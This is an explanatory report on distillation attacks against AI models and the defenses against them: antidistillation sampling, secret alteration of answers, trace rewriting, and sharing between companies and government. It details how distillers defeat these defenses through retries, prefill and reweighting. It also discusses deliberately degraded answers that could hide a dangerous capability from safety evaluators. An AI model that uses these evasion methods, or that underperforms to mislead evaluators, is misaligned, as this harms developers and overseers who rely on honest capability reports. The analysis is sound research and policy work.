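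Some of this work began before the agencies published the advisory on September 8. Anthropic's restriction on editing applied to accounts created from August 31, and the Tübingen group had already reported its findings to the providers. OpenAI's November report gives other developers more specific advice on traces than the agencies do. It recommends looking for leaked reasoning in tool calls as well as answers, and recording every successful attack so that developers can retry it after each update.

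## Should developers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers?

Even if a developer hides a model's reasoning trace, a distiller can still train on the answers, because every customer has to receive them. The NSA, CISA and FBI want developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the alterations, but not the suspects.

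A developer would also have to alter answers in different ways, because distillers check the quality of what they collect and can easily find and repair a change that always takes the same form. For instance, if every altered explanation lacked its last step, a distiller could have another model write it.

### Ways to change an answer

Suppose a customer asks why a program crashes. The model finds that the program divides by the length of a list that is sometimes empty. It explains how it traced the error, suggests a check for empty lists and points out the same mistake in another function.

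A developer could make this answer less useful for training by having the model reason less deeply and give the fix with little explanation. The model could also give a different correct fix, such as catching the error when it occurs, or keep the content and change the style. SecureWorld's account of the advisory includes all three options. A developer could go further and pass the request to a weaker model, which might fix the first bug and miss the second.

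It is hard to hurt a distiller without hurting an honest customer, because both want the same thing from the answer. If the developer changed only the answer's style or its route to the solution, the customer would barely notice, but the student model would still get a correct solution to imitate. Answering with a weaker model would teach the student less, but it would also leave the customer with a bug.

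Grades are easier to alter without anyone noticing. If a distiller asks a model to mark answers as right or wrong, the developer could reverse one mark in ten, and no single mark would look odd. But the distiller could ask for each mark three times and go with the majority. If the reversals were independent, the share of wrong marks would fall from 10 percent to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3 percent, at three times the price. A schoolteacher who used the same model to mark essays and came under suspicion by mistake would probably ask only once.

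Differential privacy, which appears in NIST's taxonomy of defenses, is much harder to apply to text. It is a mathematical guarantee about a randomized procedure $M$ that takes a set of records and produces an output. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

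With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10.5 percent. The output therefore reveals little about that person, but it can still reveal the model's abilities.

To hide an ability, the guarantee would have to compare two models instead of two sets of records, so that an answer revealed little about whether a strong or a weak model wrote it. But if the weak model solves 30 percent of a customer's problems and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then under this guarantee the strong one could solve at most 30 × 1.105, or about 33 percent. The customer would lose nearly all of the strong model's advantage. The guarantee also weakens with use, because the values of $\varepsilon$ for separate answers add up. After 1,000 answers the total would be 100, which gives no protection.

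In a looser sense, a developer could alter its answers just by adding randomness to the choice of each token. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They raised the teacher model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, and trained a student model on the resulting math solutions. The teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20 percent before the student did worse than it would have with no distillation.

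### Choosing tokens that harm the student

Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed antidistillation sampling to get a better trade-off than random noise. The method shifts the teacher model toward plausible tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

The developer doesn't know which student model the distiller will use, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on a set of test problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. Training the proxy on a token shifts its weights slightly to make that token more likely. If this shift raises $\ell$, the token is harmful to the student, and the teacher should choose it more often.

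Testing every candidate this way would be far too slow, since a vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens and the teacher chooses a new one at every step. The researchers found a shortcut. For a small training step, the change in $\ell$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ and the gradient of the token's log-probability. An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of training on each token and measuring the loss, the developer can move the weights once in the direction that raises the loss, and see which tokens become more likely. The harm score of a token is then

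$$\hat\Delta(\text{token}) = \frac{\log p(\text{token};\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(\text{token};\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $\ell$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The weights $\theta_P + \epsilon g$ belong to a slightly damaged copy of the proxy, which the developer makes once and keeps. At each step, the developer runs the proxy and its damaged copy, and the tokens that the damaged copy favors get high scores. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

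$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token}) + \lambda \hat\Delta(\text{token})\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. The table uses invented numbers, a temperature of 1 and a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Harm score | Probability at λ = 0.2 | Probability at λ = 0.4 |
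|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | −2 | 35% | 0.06% |
| "then" | 40% | +3 | 63% | 0.3% |
| "fiber" | 0.0001% | +50 | 2% | 99.7% |

At the lower strength, the teacher mostly switches between two sensible words. At the higher strength, an absurd word becomes much more likely than either because it has a large harm score.

When this method altered the teacher's traces enough to leave the student worse off than with no distillation, the teacher still solved 70 percent of the problems, compared with 20 percent when plain noise was used to the same effect. Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The proxy and student came from different model families, so the developer doesn't have to guess the distiller's model exactly.

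The published traces show how quickly the text deteriorates. At a setting where the teacher scored 82 percent, its solution to a problem about saving for a wallet is readable, apart from a stray "beverage" and a final line about "Stingy Betty". At a setting where it scored 71 percent, its solution to a problem about the price of paintings opens with the word "fiber" repeated many times, then an apology that the model is only there to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call one another). The teacher then works out the correct answer of $1,200. A distiller that kept only the answers would lose nothing here, but anyone who read the trace would know something was wrong.

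### Distillers who adapt

The student in that experiment trained on every trace unaltered, but a real distiller can be more selective. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues repeated the test with a student that first estimates how useful each trace is. They are at Stanford, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and the National University of Singapore.

The adaptive student uses a set of test problems to check whether training on a given trace would lower its loss on them. A trace with estimated value $v$ gets a training weight proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where $\eta$ controls how selective the student is. If $\eta = 1$ and two traces have values 2 and 0, the first gets 88 percent of the weight. A trace that degenerates into repetitions of the word "raiding" gets very little weight.

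The researchers also designed a cheaper defense, Product-of-Experts, which combines the teacher with a proxy student:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma} \times p_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

Suppose there are two possible next steps, and the teacher gives the clever one a probability of 80 percent while the proxy gives it 10 percent. At $\gamma = 0.65$, the defense lowers the clever step's probability to 28 percent. The defense mostly removes the teacher's advantage over the smaller proxy, so it is a gradual version of sending the request to a weaker model.

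The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The passive student trained on all traces equally.

| Test and defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.64× |
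| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. The teacher also lost 5 points, so the defense hurt the developer's customers about as much as it hurt an adaptive distiller. The tradeoff was better on MATH, where the teacher lost less than a point and the adaptive student about two, though those results vary more between runs. The defense gave some protection in every case, but the adaptive student only reweighted traces it already had, so Allouah and colleagues regard its scores as a minimum for what a distiller could achieve.

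Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tried even simpler countermeasures on the same teacher, proxy and student. They gave the distiller 5,231 GSM8K questions and looked at settings where the teacher stayed at least 70 percent accurate. In the original test, the student performed worse at the stronger of these settings than it did with no distillation. Deleting the repeated passages from the traces was enough to reverse that at every setting.

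They then let the distiller ask again when it got a wrong answer. With about 10,500 queries, twice the number of questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. A developer can't easily prevent this, because honest customers retry too. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who needs a correct answer has to ask 1.4 times on average. A stronger defense makes honest customers retry more, so a distiller can also retry more without standing out. But the distiller must be able to recognize a wrong answer, which is easy for arithmetic or code with tests and difficult for a legal memo.

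The last countermeasure was to start every answer with the word "First", using prefill, a feature of some APIs that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. This raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 points, and with enough queries accuracy recovered almost fully at every setting. The teacher's next words were much less noisy after one sensible word. Libon and colleagues conclude that the same defense can reduce a student's accuracy by 40 percent or by only a few percent, depending on what the distiller can do. Claims about a defense therefore mean little unless they specify the distiller's capabilities.

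In a newer study, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a company building a strong model would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained a student of 0.5 billion parameters on traces with three levels of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's score by 10, 30 and 86 percent. The altered traces clearly hurt the student straight after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder levels scored almost the same as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation.

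Javaheri and colleagues' explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more common. A trace with some odd words may still show the student a method it would never have tried, which is enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Only the strongest level did lasting damage, which they attribute to the student having had a very bad teacher. They consider even the 10 percent loss too high for a commercial product.

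In the same study, researchers had a small model expand summaries of reasoning into full-length traces, then trained a student on those. After reinforcement learning, that student improved about as much as one trained on the original traces. In OpenAI's cybersecurity comparison, however, the student trained on summaries was still behind after a short round of reinforcement learning. Giving distillers shallower reasoning may therefore make their models worse at hard tasks, but they can recover much of the loss with their own training.

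### How far the experiments apply

These experiments test the defense under unrealistic conditions, some of which favor it and some of which count against it. They assume that every customer would get the teacher's less accurate answers, which is why the researchers look for defenses that lower accuracy by only a few points. The agencies want developers to alter answers only for suspects. A developer that was sure of its suspects could accept a much larger drop in accuracy, and take three times as long to generate the answers, because only distillers would be affected.

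In the experiments, however, every trace came from the defended teacher. A real distiller collects from thousands of accounts, and the developer will recognize only some of them. If the developer alters the answers it sends to a fifth of the accounts, the rest still supply clean data, and a student that reweights its data will rely on that.

The experiments also alter reasoning traces, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already hide behind summaries. Those companies would have to alter the answers themselves, and an answer can tolerate fewer odd words than a long trace can. For example, a single stray token can stop a program from running. The experiments used small models on mathematics, so they are weak evidence about a frontier model that writes software.

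### Why the agencies want secrecy

A distiller's routing software switches accounts when it gets an error message but not when it gets an altered answer, so the distiller keeps paying for the account and storing its answers. Because the alterations are secret, a distiller that knows some of its data may be bad has to check all of it, including answers from unaffected accounts. If it buys from gray-market resellers, some of whom secretly substitute cheaper models, it may blame the reseller for the bad answers.

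The direct financial damage is small. In the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, the average account made about 26 exchanges a day. If a developer alters an account's answers for 28 days without the distiller noticing, and each exchange costs 2 cents, the distiller wastes

28 × 26 × $0.02 ≈ $15

Closing the account would cost the distiller more than that if a replacement costs $100, and less if it costs $2. The case for secret alteration therefore depends mainly on how much it damages the student, and the experiments give little reason to expect much damage from subtle changes.

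Stronger changes would do more damage, but a distiller would notice them sooner. Suppose a model normally answers 87 percent of a distiller's test questions correctly and the altered version answers 82 percent. To detect this drop four times out of five, with a false alarm one time in 20, the distiller would need about 390 test questions. At 26 a day, that would take 15 days and use about a third of what the average account in the Alibaba campaign sent in total. If the alteration reduced the score to 60 percent, about 16 questions would be enough. If the developer altered the answers to a whole network of linked accounts, the distiller could also detect the small drop more easily by spreading its 390 questions over the network.

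Response times can also reveal that answers are being altered. In Allouah and colleagues' implementation, antidistillation sampling made the teacher almost three times as slow on GSM8K. If an answer that normally takes ten seconds takes 29, the delay alone could make a distiller suspicious. The developer could hide it by delaying other customers' answers, which would be unreasonable, or by finding a faster method.

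Several research groups are now trying to make the changes harder to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) accounts for the risk of detection by requiring reasoning traces that look normal but make poor training data. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) criticizes earlier work for judging the teacher model only by its accuracy, since a correct answer can follow an unreadable trace. Its method adjusts the teacher's token scores to try to keep the reasoning fluent.

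Another approach is to rewrite the trace after the teacher finishes it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is close to random guessing. The researchers had limited success when they replaced only 30 tokens in a trace, which they suspect was too few. Their more effective method for math problems changed over 100 tokens on average. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of a trace. Javaheri and colleagues note that no earlier study had tested a defense after reinforcement learning, so students may not stay at 10 percent after such training.

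*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) comes closest to the agencies' suggestion of changing the style, by having the teacher write in a disruptive persona. The idea is based on a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that students improve at reasoning largely by imitating the style of the traces. If so, a change of style could harm a student more than its harmless appearance suggests. A distiller that recognized the persona could have another model rewrite the traces in plain prose, which would take one more pass over the data.

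### Honest customers and lost trust

The Next Web objects that the government is advising companies to quietly degrade service for people they have proven nothing against. The number of honest customers affected depends on how sure a developer must be before it alters answers. If it acted on a single classifier like the one in the earlier example, it would alter the answers of eleven honest accounts for every distiller. If the alterations lowered accuracy by five percentage points, an honest customer who asked 200 questions would get about ten more wrong answers. If Hsiao is right that the agencies mean only "high-confidence" cases, far fewer honest customers would be affected, though the harm to each would be the same.

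A wrongly blocked customer sees an error message, complains and perhaps switches to a competitor, but does not act on a bad answer. A customer who unknowingly receives altered answers could use them in a bridge calculation or a patient leaflet. That customer would also be paying full price for a worse product, which could expose the developer to legal claims.

Complaints also help the developer correct its classifier by showing which honest customers were wrongly flagged as distillers. Customers who don't know their answers have been altered don't complain. A developer that secretly altered answers would have to find its mistakes by reviewing accounts at random, and it would have less incentive to look for them.

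A developer that alters its answers to a transfer station's account also affects the station's other customers, most of whom aren't distilling anything, though they may be breaking the rules on access.

Secretly altering answers can reduce trust even among customers who receive unaltered ones. A model that is right 87 percent of the time already makes ordinary mistakes, and once customers know that some mistakes may be deliberate, they can't tell which kind they have received. Customers who use automated scripts and repetitive prompts, as distillers do, have the most reason to suspect that a mistake was deliberate.

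### Benchmarks and safety tests

Altered answers usually make a model look weaker than it is. On a public benchmark, they lower the model's score by a few points and mislead anyone who is choosing a model. In a safety test, they can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose an outside evaluator plans to issue a warning if a model can complete more than half of a set of cyberattack exercises. The model can complete 55 percent, but the evaluator's heavy, repetitive traffic triggers the defense, and with altered answers the model completes 48 percent. The evaluator then reports that the model is below the threshold, although every customer who has not triggered the defense can use the more capable version.

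The agencies try to prevent this by having developers inform researchers and evaluators. That works for an organization with a contract and a known account. But some evaluators deliberately use an ordinary account to test what ordinary customers get. The developer could give their account special treatment if they identified themselves, but if they stay anonymous, they may receive altered answers and publish the results as genuine.

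A developer could avoid part of this problem by announcing that it alters some answers, without revealing which accounts are affected or how. Distillers would learn little from this, since they can read the advisory. Researchers would at least know to repeat their tests through a second account and compare the results. The developer could also store the original answer alongside each altered one. If it later cleared an account of suspicion, it could send the customer the originals and a refund, and tell an evaluator which results to discard. Storing the originals would be difficult when a business customer's contract forbids the developer to keep its data.

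If a developer is confident that an account belongs to a distiller, closing it is usually better than altering its answers. A ban certainly stops collection through that account, and an honest customer can appeal it. Altering answers has an advantage when the operator can replace a banned account within minutes and the developer wants to keep watching the network. Even then, a competent distiller may repair most of the damage. If an account is merely suspicious, the developer can lower its limits or ask the customer to verify their identity, and neither measure gives anybody a false answer.

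### What companies do

Most measures that developers have disclosed are visible to customers. Anthropic and OpenAI close accounts and block requests, and both show summaries in place of reasoning traces. Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it, and that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities. These changes make outputs less useful to a distiller, but they apply to everyone, and customers can read about them in the documentation.

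In its February post, Anthropic said it was also developing safeguards in its products, API and models to make outputs less effective for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". This description fits secret alteration, summaries and limits on editing conversations equally well. Anthropic did not say whether it would tell the affected accounts.

Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, revealed a feature that silently adds fabricated tool definitions to sessions. They cite a March 2026 blog post by a writer named Kim, who examined the leak. A tool definition describes something a model can call on, such as a command to search files. Someone who recorded these sessions to train a student model would also record the fabricated definitions, and the student model might learn to call tools that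 don't exist.

Libon and colleagues count this as a deployed defense against distillation. Unlike the agencies' proposal, which would make the answer worse, it adds false material to the model's instructions. They describe it as a feature of the command-line program and don't mention a list of suspects. An honest programmer would probably never notice it unless the model tried to use one of the fabricated tools. The leak also exposed a feature that summarizes what Claude writes between tool calls.

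The Claude Code case became public only through a leak, and a company that secretly altered its answers would have little reason to announce it. Public statements therefore can't show how common the practice is at OpenAI, Google or xAI. An outsider could test for it by sending the same few hundred questions through a lightly used account and a heavily used one, then comparing the scores.

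## How can companies and government agencies share what they detect?

Developers decide whether to close an account or alter a model's answers based on what they can see on their own services. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and access routes "to avoid single-point detection". They say DeepSeek collected outputs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare their records.

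### A campaign split three ways

A hypothetical distiller wants 90,000 answers about tax law in a week and divides the prompts equally among three developers. It has 50 payment cards and uses each to open two accounts at each developer, for 100 accounts at each and 300 in total. Each developer investigates any card that pays for more than four accounts, and any topic on which it receives more than 50,000 near-identical prompts in a week.

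| | What each developer sees | What all three see together | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts per card | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Near-identical prompts in the week | 30,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 |

Many people keep one account for work and one for home, so a card linked to two accounts is not unusual. None of the developers investigates, but the campaign would exceed both limits if they pooled their records.

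Suppose one developer finds the campaign some other way and closes its 100 accounts. The distiller's routing software moves the traffic to the other two developers. Each now receives 45,000 prompts, which is still below the limit. Unless the first developer warns the other two, the distiller still gets its 90,000 answers.

Pooling also helps when each company has only weak evidence. Suppose the odds that a customer is a distiller start at 1 to 9,999, and three developers each notice a different sign that is ten times as common among distillers as among honest customers. One sign alone raises the odds to about 1 to 1,000, which hardly justifies an investigation. If the signs are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, to about 1 to 10, which could reasonably justify 15 minutes of an analyst's time.

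However, a graduate student benchmarking three models will look suspicious to all three developers. Payment records can help clear the student, who needs only one account at each company, not 100.

### Which records help, and which are sensitive

| Record | What a match between companies suggests | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The same person or group pays for accounts at both | They identify the cardholder, who may be the victim of a theft |
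| Network addresses | Requests pass through the same server | Thousands of VPN or university users may share the address |
| Prompt patterns | The accounts want the same material | Prompts can contain a customer's confidential text |
| Account clusters | The accounts have one operator | They reveal how the company links accounts |

Developers can reduce some of the risk by sharing less. If a distiller uses a prompt template, a developer can share the fixed wording and leave out the text that changes from prompt to prompt. This doesn't work for companies that forward their own customers' requests, since those prompts follow no template. Developers also can't check cloud customers' payment records without the cloud platform's help.

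Developers can compare payment cards without revealing the numbers, but exchanging hashes of the numbers protects them very little. A hash is the output of a public scrambling formula, so anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. A 16-digit card number starts with at least six digits that identify the issuer and ends with a check digit, which leaves at most a billion possibilities per issuer, and a computer can hash them all quickly.

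A technique called private set intersection avoids this problem. Two developers convert a card number into the same number $h$, and each picks a secret exponent, $a$ or $b$. The first sends $h^a$ to the second, which raises it to the power $b$. The second sends $h^b$ to the first, which raises it to the power $a$. Both calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime number, and they give the same result:

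$$(h^a)^b = h^{ab} = (h^b)^a$$

With toy values of $h = 3$, $a = 5$, $b = 7$ and the prime 23, the first developer sends 13, which the second turns into 9. The second sends 2, which the first also turns into 9, so they know they have the same card. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work backward from what was sent. Each developer learns which cards they have in common and how many cards the other submitted, but not the numbers of the cards they don't share. It would still be better to submit only the cards of suspicious accounts, because comparing whole customer lists would show each company how many customers it shares with a rival.

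### What companies share now

In the clearest published result of sharing between companies, partners' records helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some of the campaigns it described in February 2026. The records made those attributions more reliable, but this result doesn't show that sharing helped anyone close an account sooner.

On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect adversarial distillation. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, the nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, and the companies' published figures don't show how many accounts they have closed because of one another's tips.

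The Frontier Model Forum's public contribution is a February brief describing distillation methods, which at least gives companies common names for what they see. For example, the Forum distinguishes between "critiquing", in which a distiller submits a draft chain of reasoning and asks the model to improve it, and "autograding", in which the distiller asks the model to explain how it judges an answer. If one company warns others about an increase in critiquing, they know what to search for. But the Forum also warns that people use each of these methods for harmless purposes.

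Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum, so it already brings the largest cloud platforms together with several leading developers. Aggregators don't belong to it, and xAI was not a member in 2025, although the agencies count its Grok models among the distillers' targets. In the example above, if one of the three developers were outside the group, members would not see a third of the campaign.

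### What the government shares

In NSTM-4, the White House promised to tell US AI companies who was distilling their models and how. The September advisory is the main public result of that promise. The agencies published no access logs with it, so developers have no list of addresses or payment cards to search for in their own records. The agencies may have given companies more in private. Some of what they know probably comes from intelligence, and they can show classified material only to company employees with a security clearance.

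Companies also send information to the government, for example by reporting fraud to the FBI's complaint center, but the agencies have not disclosed whether any such report led to action against a distiller. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, believes the most important gap in existing law is that the government and targeted companies have no systematic way to exchange intelligence. When the NSA announced the advisory, it added infrastructure providers to the companies it wants to cooperate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. These providers presumably include the firms that rent servers to transfer stations.

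On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models, after classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. About five pages of its recommendations cover sharing threat information and strengthening defenses, and about one page covers penalizing distillers.

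On April 24 the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to raise the alleged distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with foreign governments, and it sent a formal message to Beijing. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (May 2026) argues that this diplomacy matters because the United States needs other countries' help to disrupt proxy operators outside China. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) thought the administration's plans were reasonable and likely to make some difference, but they reminded him of the measures that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

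### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts judge most of them by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security expects narrow sharing about distillation to pass this test, but only after a separate analysis of each case, and it expects cautious company lawyers to slow sharing in the meantime. It cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust guidance was limiting what the Forum's members exchanged.

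The risk depends heavily on what the companies do with the information. They are exchanging evidence if one developer tells another that a card is linked to 40 false identities, and the second checks its own records and makes its own decision. An agreement to refuse everyone on a common list looks much more like a boycott, because the companies would be jointly shutting out customers.

Honest customers are also better protected when each developer decides separately whom to ban. Suppose three developers each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, one honest customer in a billion loses access to all three. If they use a shared ban list with the same error rate, one in 1,000 does. The real rate for separate decisions would fall somewhere in between, because the developers look for similar signs.

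In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed similar legal doubt about sharing cybersecurity information by issuing a joint statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's writer works, has asked both agencies for a similar statement on distillation and other AI security risks. Such a statement would help quickly, but a later administration could withdraw it, so the article also recommends that Congress write the protection into law.

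### Privacy and the 2015 law

Congress wrote the 2014 statement into law and extended it with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government, protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules, and exempts the sharing from antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. A developer could share the address of a distiller's server, but would have to remove the medical history that an unrelated customer of the same transfer station had pasted into a prompt.

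The act may not cover every distillation campaign, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat leaves out conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. A campaign that uses stolen cards and forged identities clearly does more than that. But if a distiller's employees buy subscriptions in their own names and save the answers, a lawyer could argue that they have only broken the terms of service. The act might then not protect a developer that shared their details. Just Security's proposed safe harbor would avoid this argument by listing the AI security risks it covers.

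The act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 before reviving it, and in May 2026 Just Security gave its next expiry date as September 30, three weeks after the agencies published their advisory. Anything companies have shared since September 30 is protected under the act only if Congress extended it again.

A developer's promises to customers can be stricter than the law. For example, its contract with a hospital may bar it from keeping the hospital's prompts or from showing them to anyone else. The developer can still share a network address or an account's creation date if the contract allows, but it has no prompts to compare if it kept none.

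### Why rivals hold back

Sending a useful warning can embarrass a company. To explain how a distiller got past its classifier, a developer has to tell competitors that the classifier failed, and perhaps how much data it lost. A competitor might also use the same method to distill the developer's models. xAI, for example, has distilled OpenAI's models.

Still, the flaw in encrypted reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is a good argument for sharing, because all three companies had it. If one company had discovered it alone and quietly fixed it, distillers could have kept taking traces from the other two. Companies could also send warnings through the Forum anonymously, although it has so few members that it may be easy to guess who sent them.

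Companies that share warnings would also have to agree on when the recipient may act. Suppose one developer is still tracing a network of 300 accounts when it warns a second, which bans its share of them that afternoon. The distiller then knows that someone has found it, and can abandon the rest before the first developer identifies who is behind them. But if the first developer waits until it has finished, the second loses more data in the meantime. Security teams already mark documents to control who may see them, and the advisory carries such a mark, but these marks don't specify when the recipient may act.

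### Bills in Congress and sanctions

The most developed proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on April 22, 2026. It would give the executive branch 180 days from becoming law to identify the foreign companies that have distilled US models and the suppliers of fraudulent accounts that helped them. Congress would receive a report 30 days later and annual updates for three years. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the first report would be due in late July 2027. That is too slow to catch a distiller that can redirect its traffic within a day, but the findings could support sanctions.

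The bill would also set up a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to send information to the government. It doesn't cover sharing among developers, which NSTM-4 promises to support. It has no antitrust safe harbor, though Just Security suggests adding one.

A public list would name the companies responsible for the distillation. The Commerce Department would then decide whether to add them to its Entity List, which restricts what US companies may export to a foreign firm. The president could also freeze their property and block transactions with them under a 1977 emergency powers law. Just Security approves of leaving the sanctions optional, because the president could then offer not to impose them on a company that stopped distilling and made verifiable commitments.

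The Entity List probably wouldn't deter much by itself. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies with state backing may accept such restrictions as a normal part of doing business. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation. But Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and the agencies say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. Uren considers chip restrictions the government's most effective tool and was disappointed that NSTM-4 didn't mention them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, also recommends that the administration link its distillation policy to chip access.

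Blocking transactions would hurt distillers more, but it would also hurt Americans. The House committees found that US companies, from start-ups to Fortune 500 firms, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Just Security notes that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on these models, and that industry groups already worry about the burden on cloud providers.

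Critics also object that the bill's definition of the offense relies too much on violations of terms of service, according to 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, as OpenAI's did in November, so a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms. The critics would prefer that the bill cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, so that the government doesn't just repeat what AI companies have told it.

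A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would create voluntary standards rather than impose sanctions. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on October 22 that Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, were sponsoring it. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of ideas around open models, then write the standards for preventing attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill would also create a roundtable of governments and AI companies at NIST, with the stated purpose of developing standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure, so distillation would be at most a side topic there.

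Neither bill is likely to pass easily. Supporters hoped to attach the Model Theft Act to the annual defense bill, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the act. Both bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House under Democratic control.

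## How much do these defenses slow the companies that distill?

Anthropic estimates that distillers now extract 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens, but this covers only tokens taken from Anthropic. Distillers also collect text from other providers, so their total could hardly change even if they got 99 percent less from Anthropic. The total could also fall sharply without making the student model noticeably less capable.

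### Where distillers can go instead

Suppose a distiller collects 60 billion tokens a month from one provider and 20 billion from each of two others. The first provider then cuts its losses by 90 percent, to 6 billion. If the distiller makes up half of the missing 54 billion from the other two, its new total is

6 + 20 + 20 + 27 = 73 billion tokens

The first provider can truthfully report a 90 percent improvement, but the distiller has lost only 27 percent of its data, or nothing if it replaces all of that.

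According to 许, Anthropic urged other developers, platforms and companies that run models for others to build defenses too, because it expects distillers to switch to less protected models otherwise. MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and it could have turned to another company's model just as fast.

A distiller loses less by switching teachers when the alternatives are nearly as good. In February, Interconnects considered Claude Opus 4.6 better than any rival at working as an agent, but expected the advantage to shrink within months. It also noted that there were already plenty of models to distill from in mathematics. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the general capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter,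 *The Epoch Brief*. A distiller shut out by one of these companies could therefore find a teacher of similar general ability at another, though perhaps not one with the same strengths.

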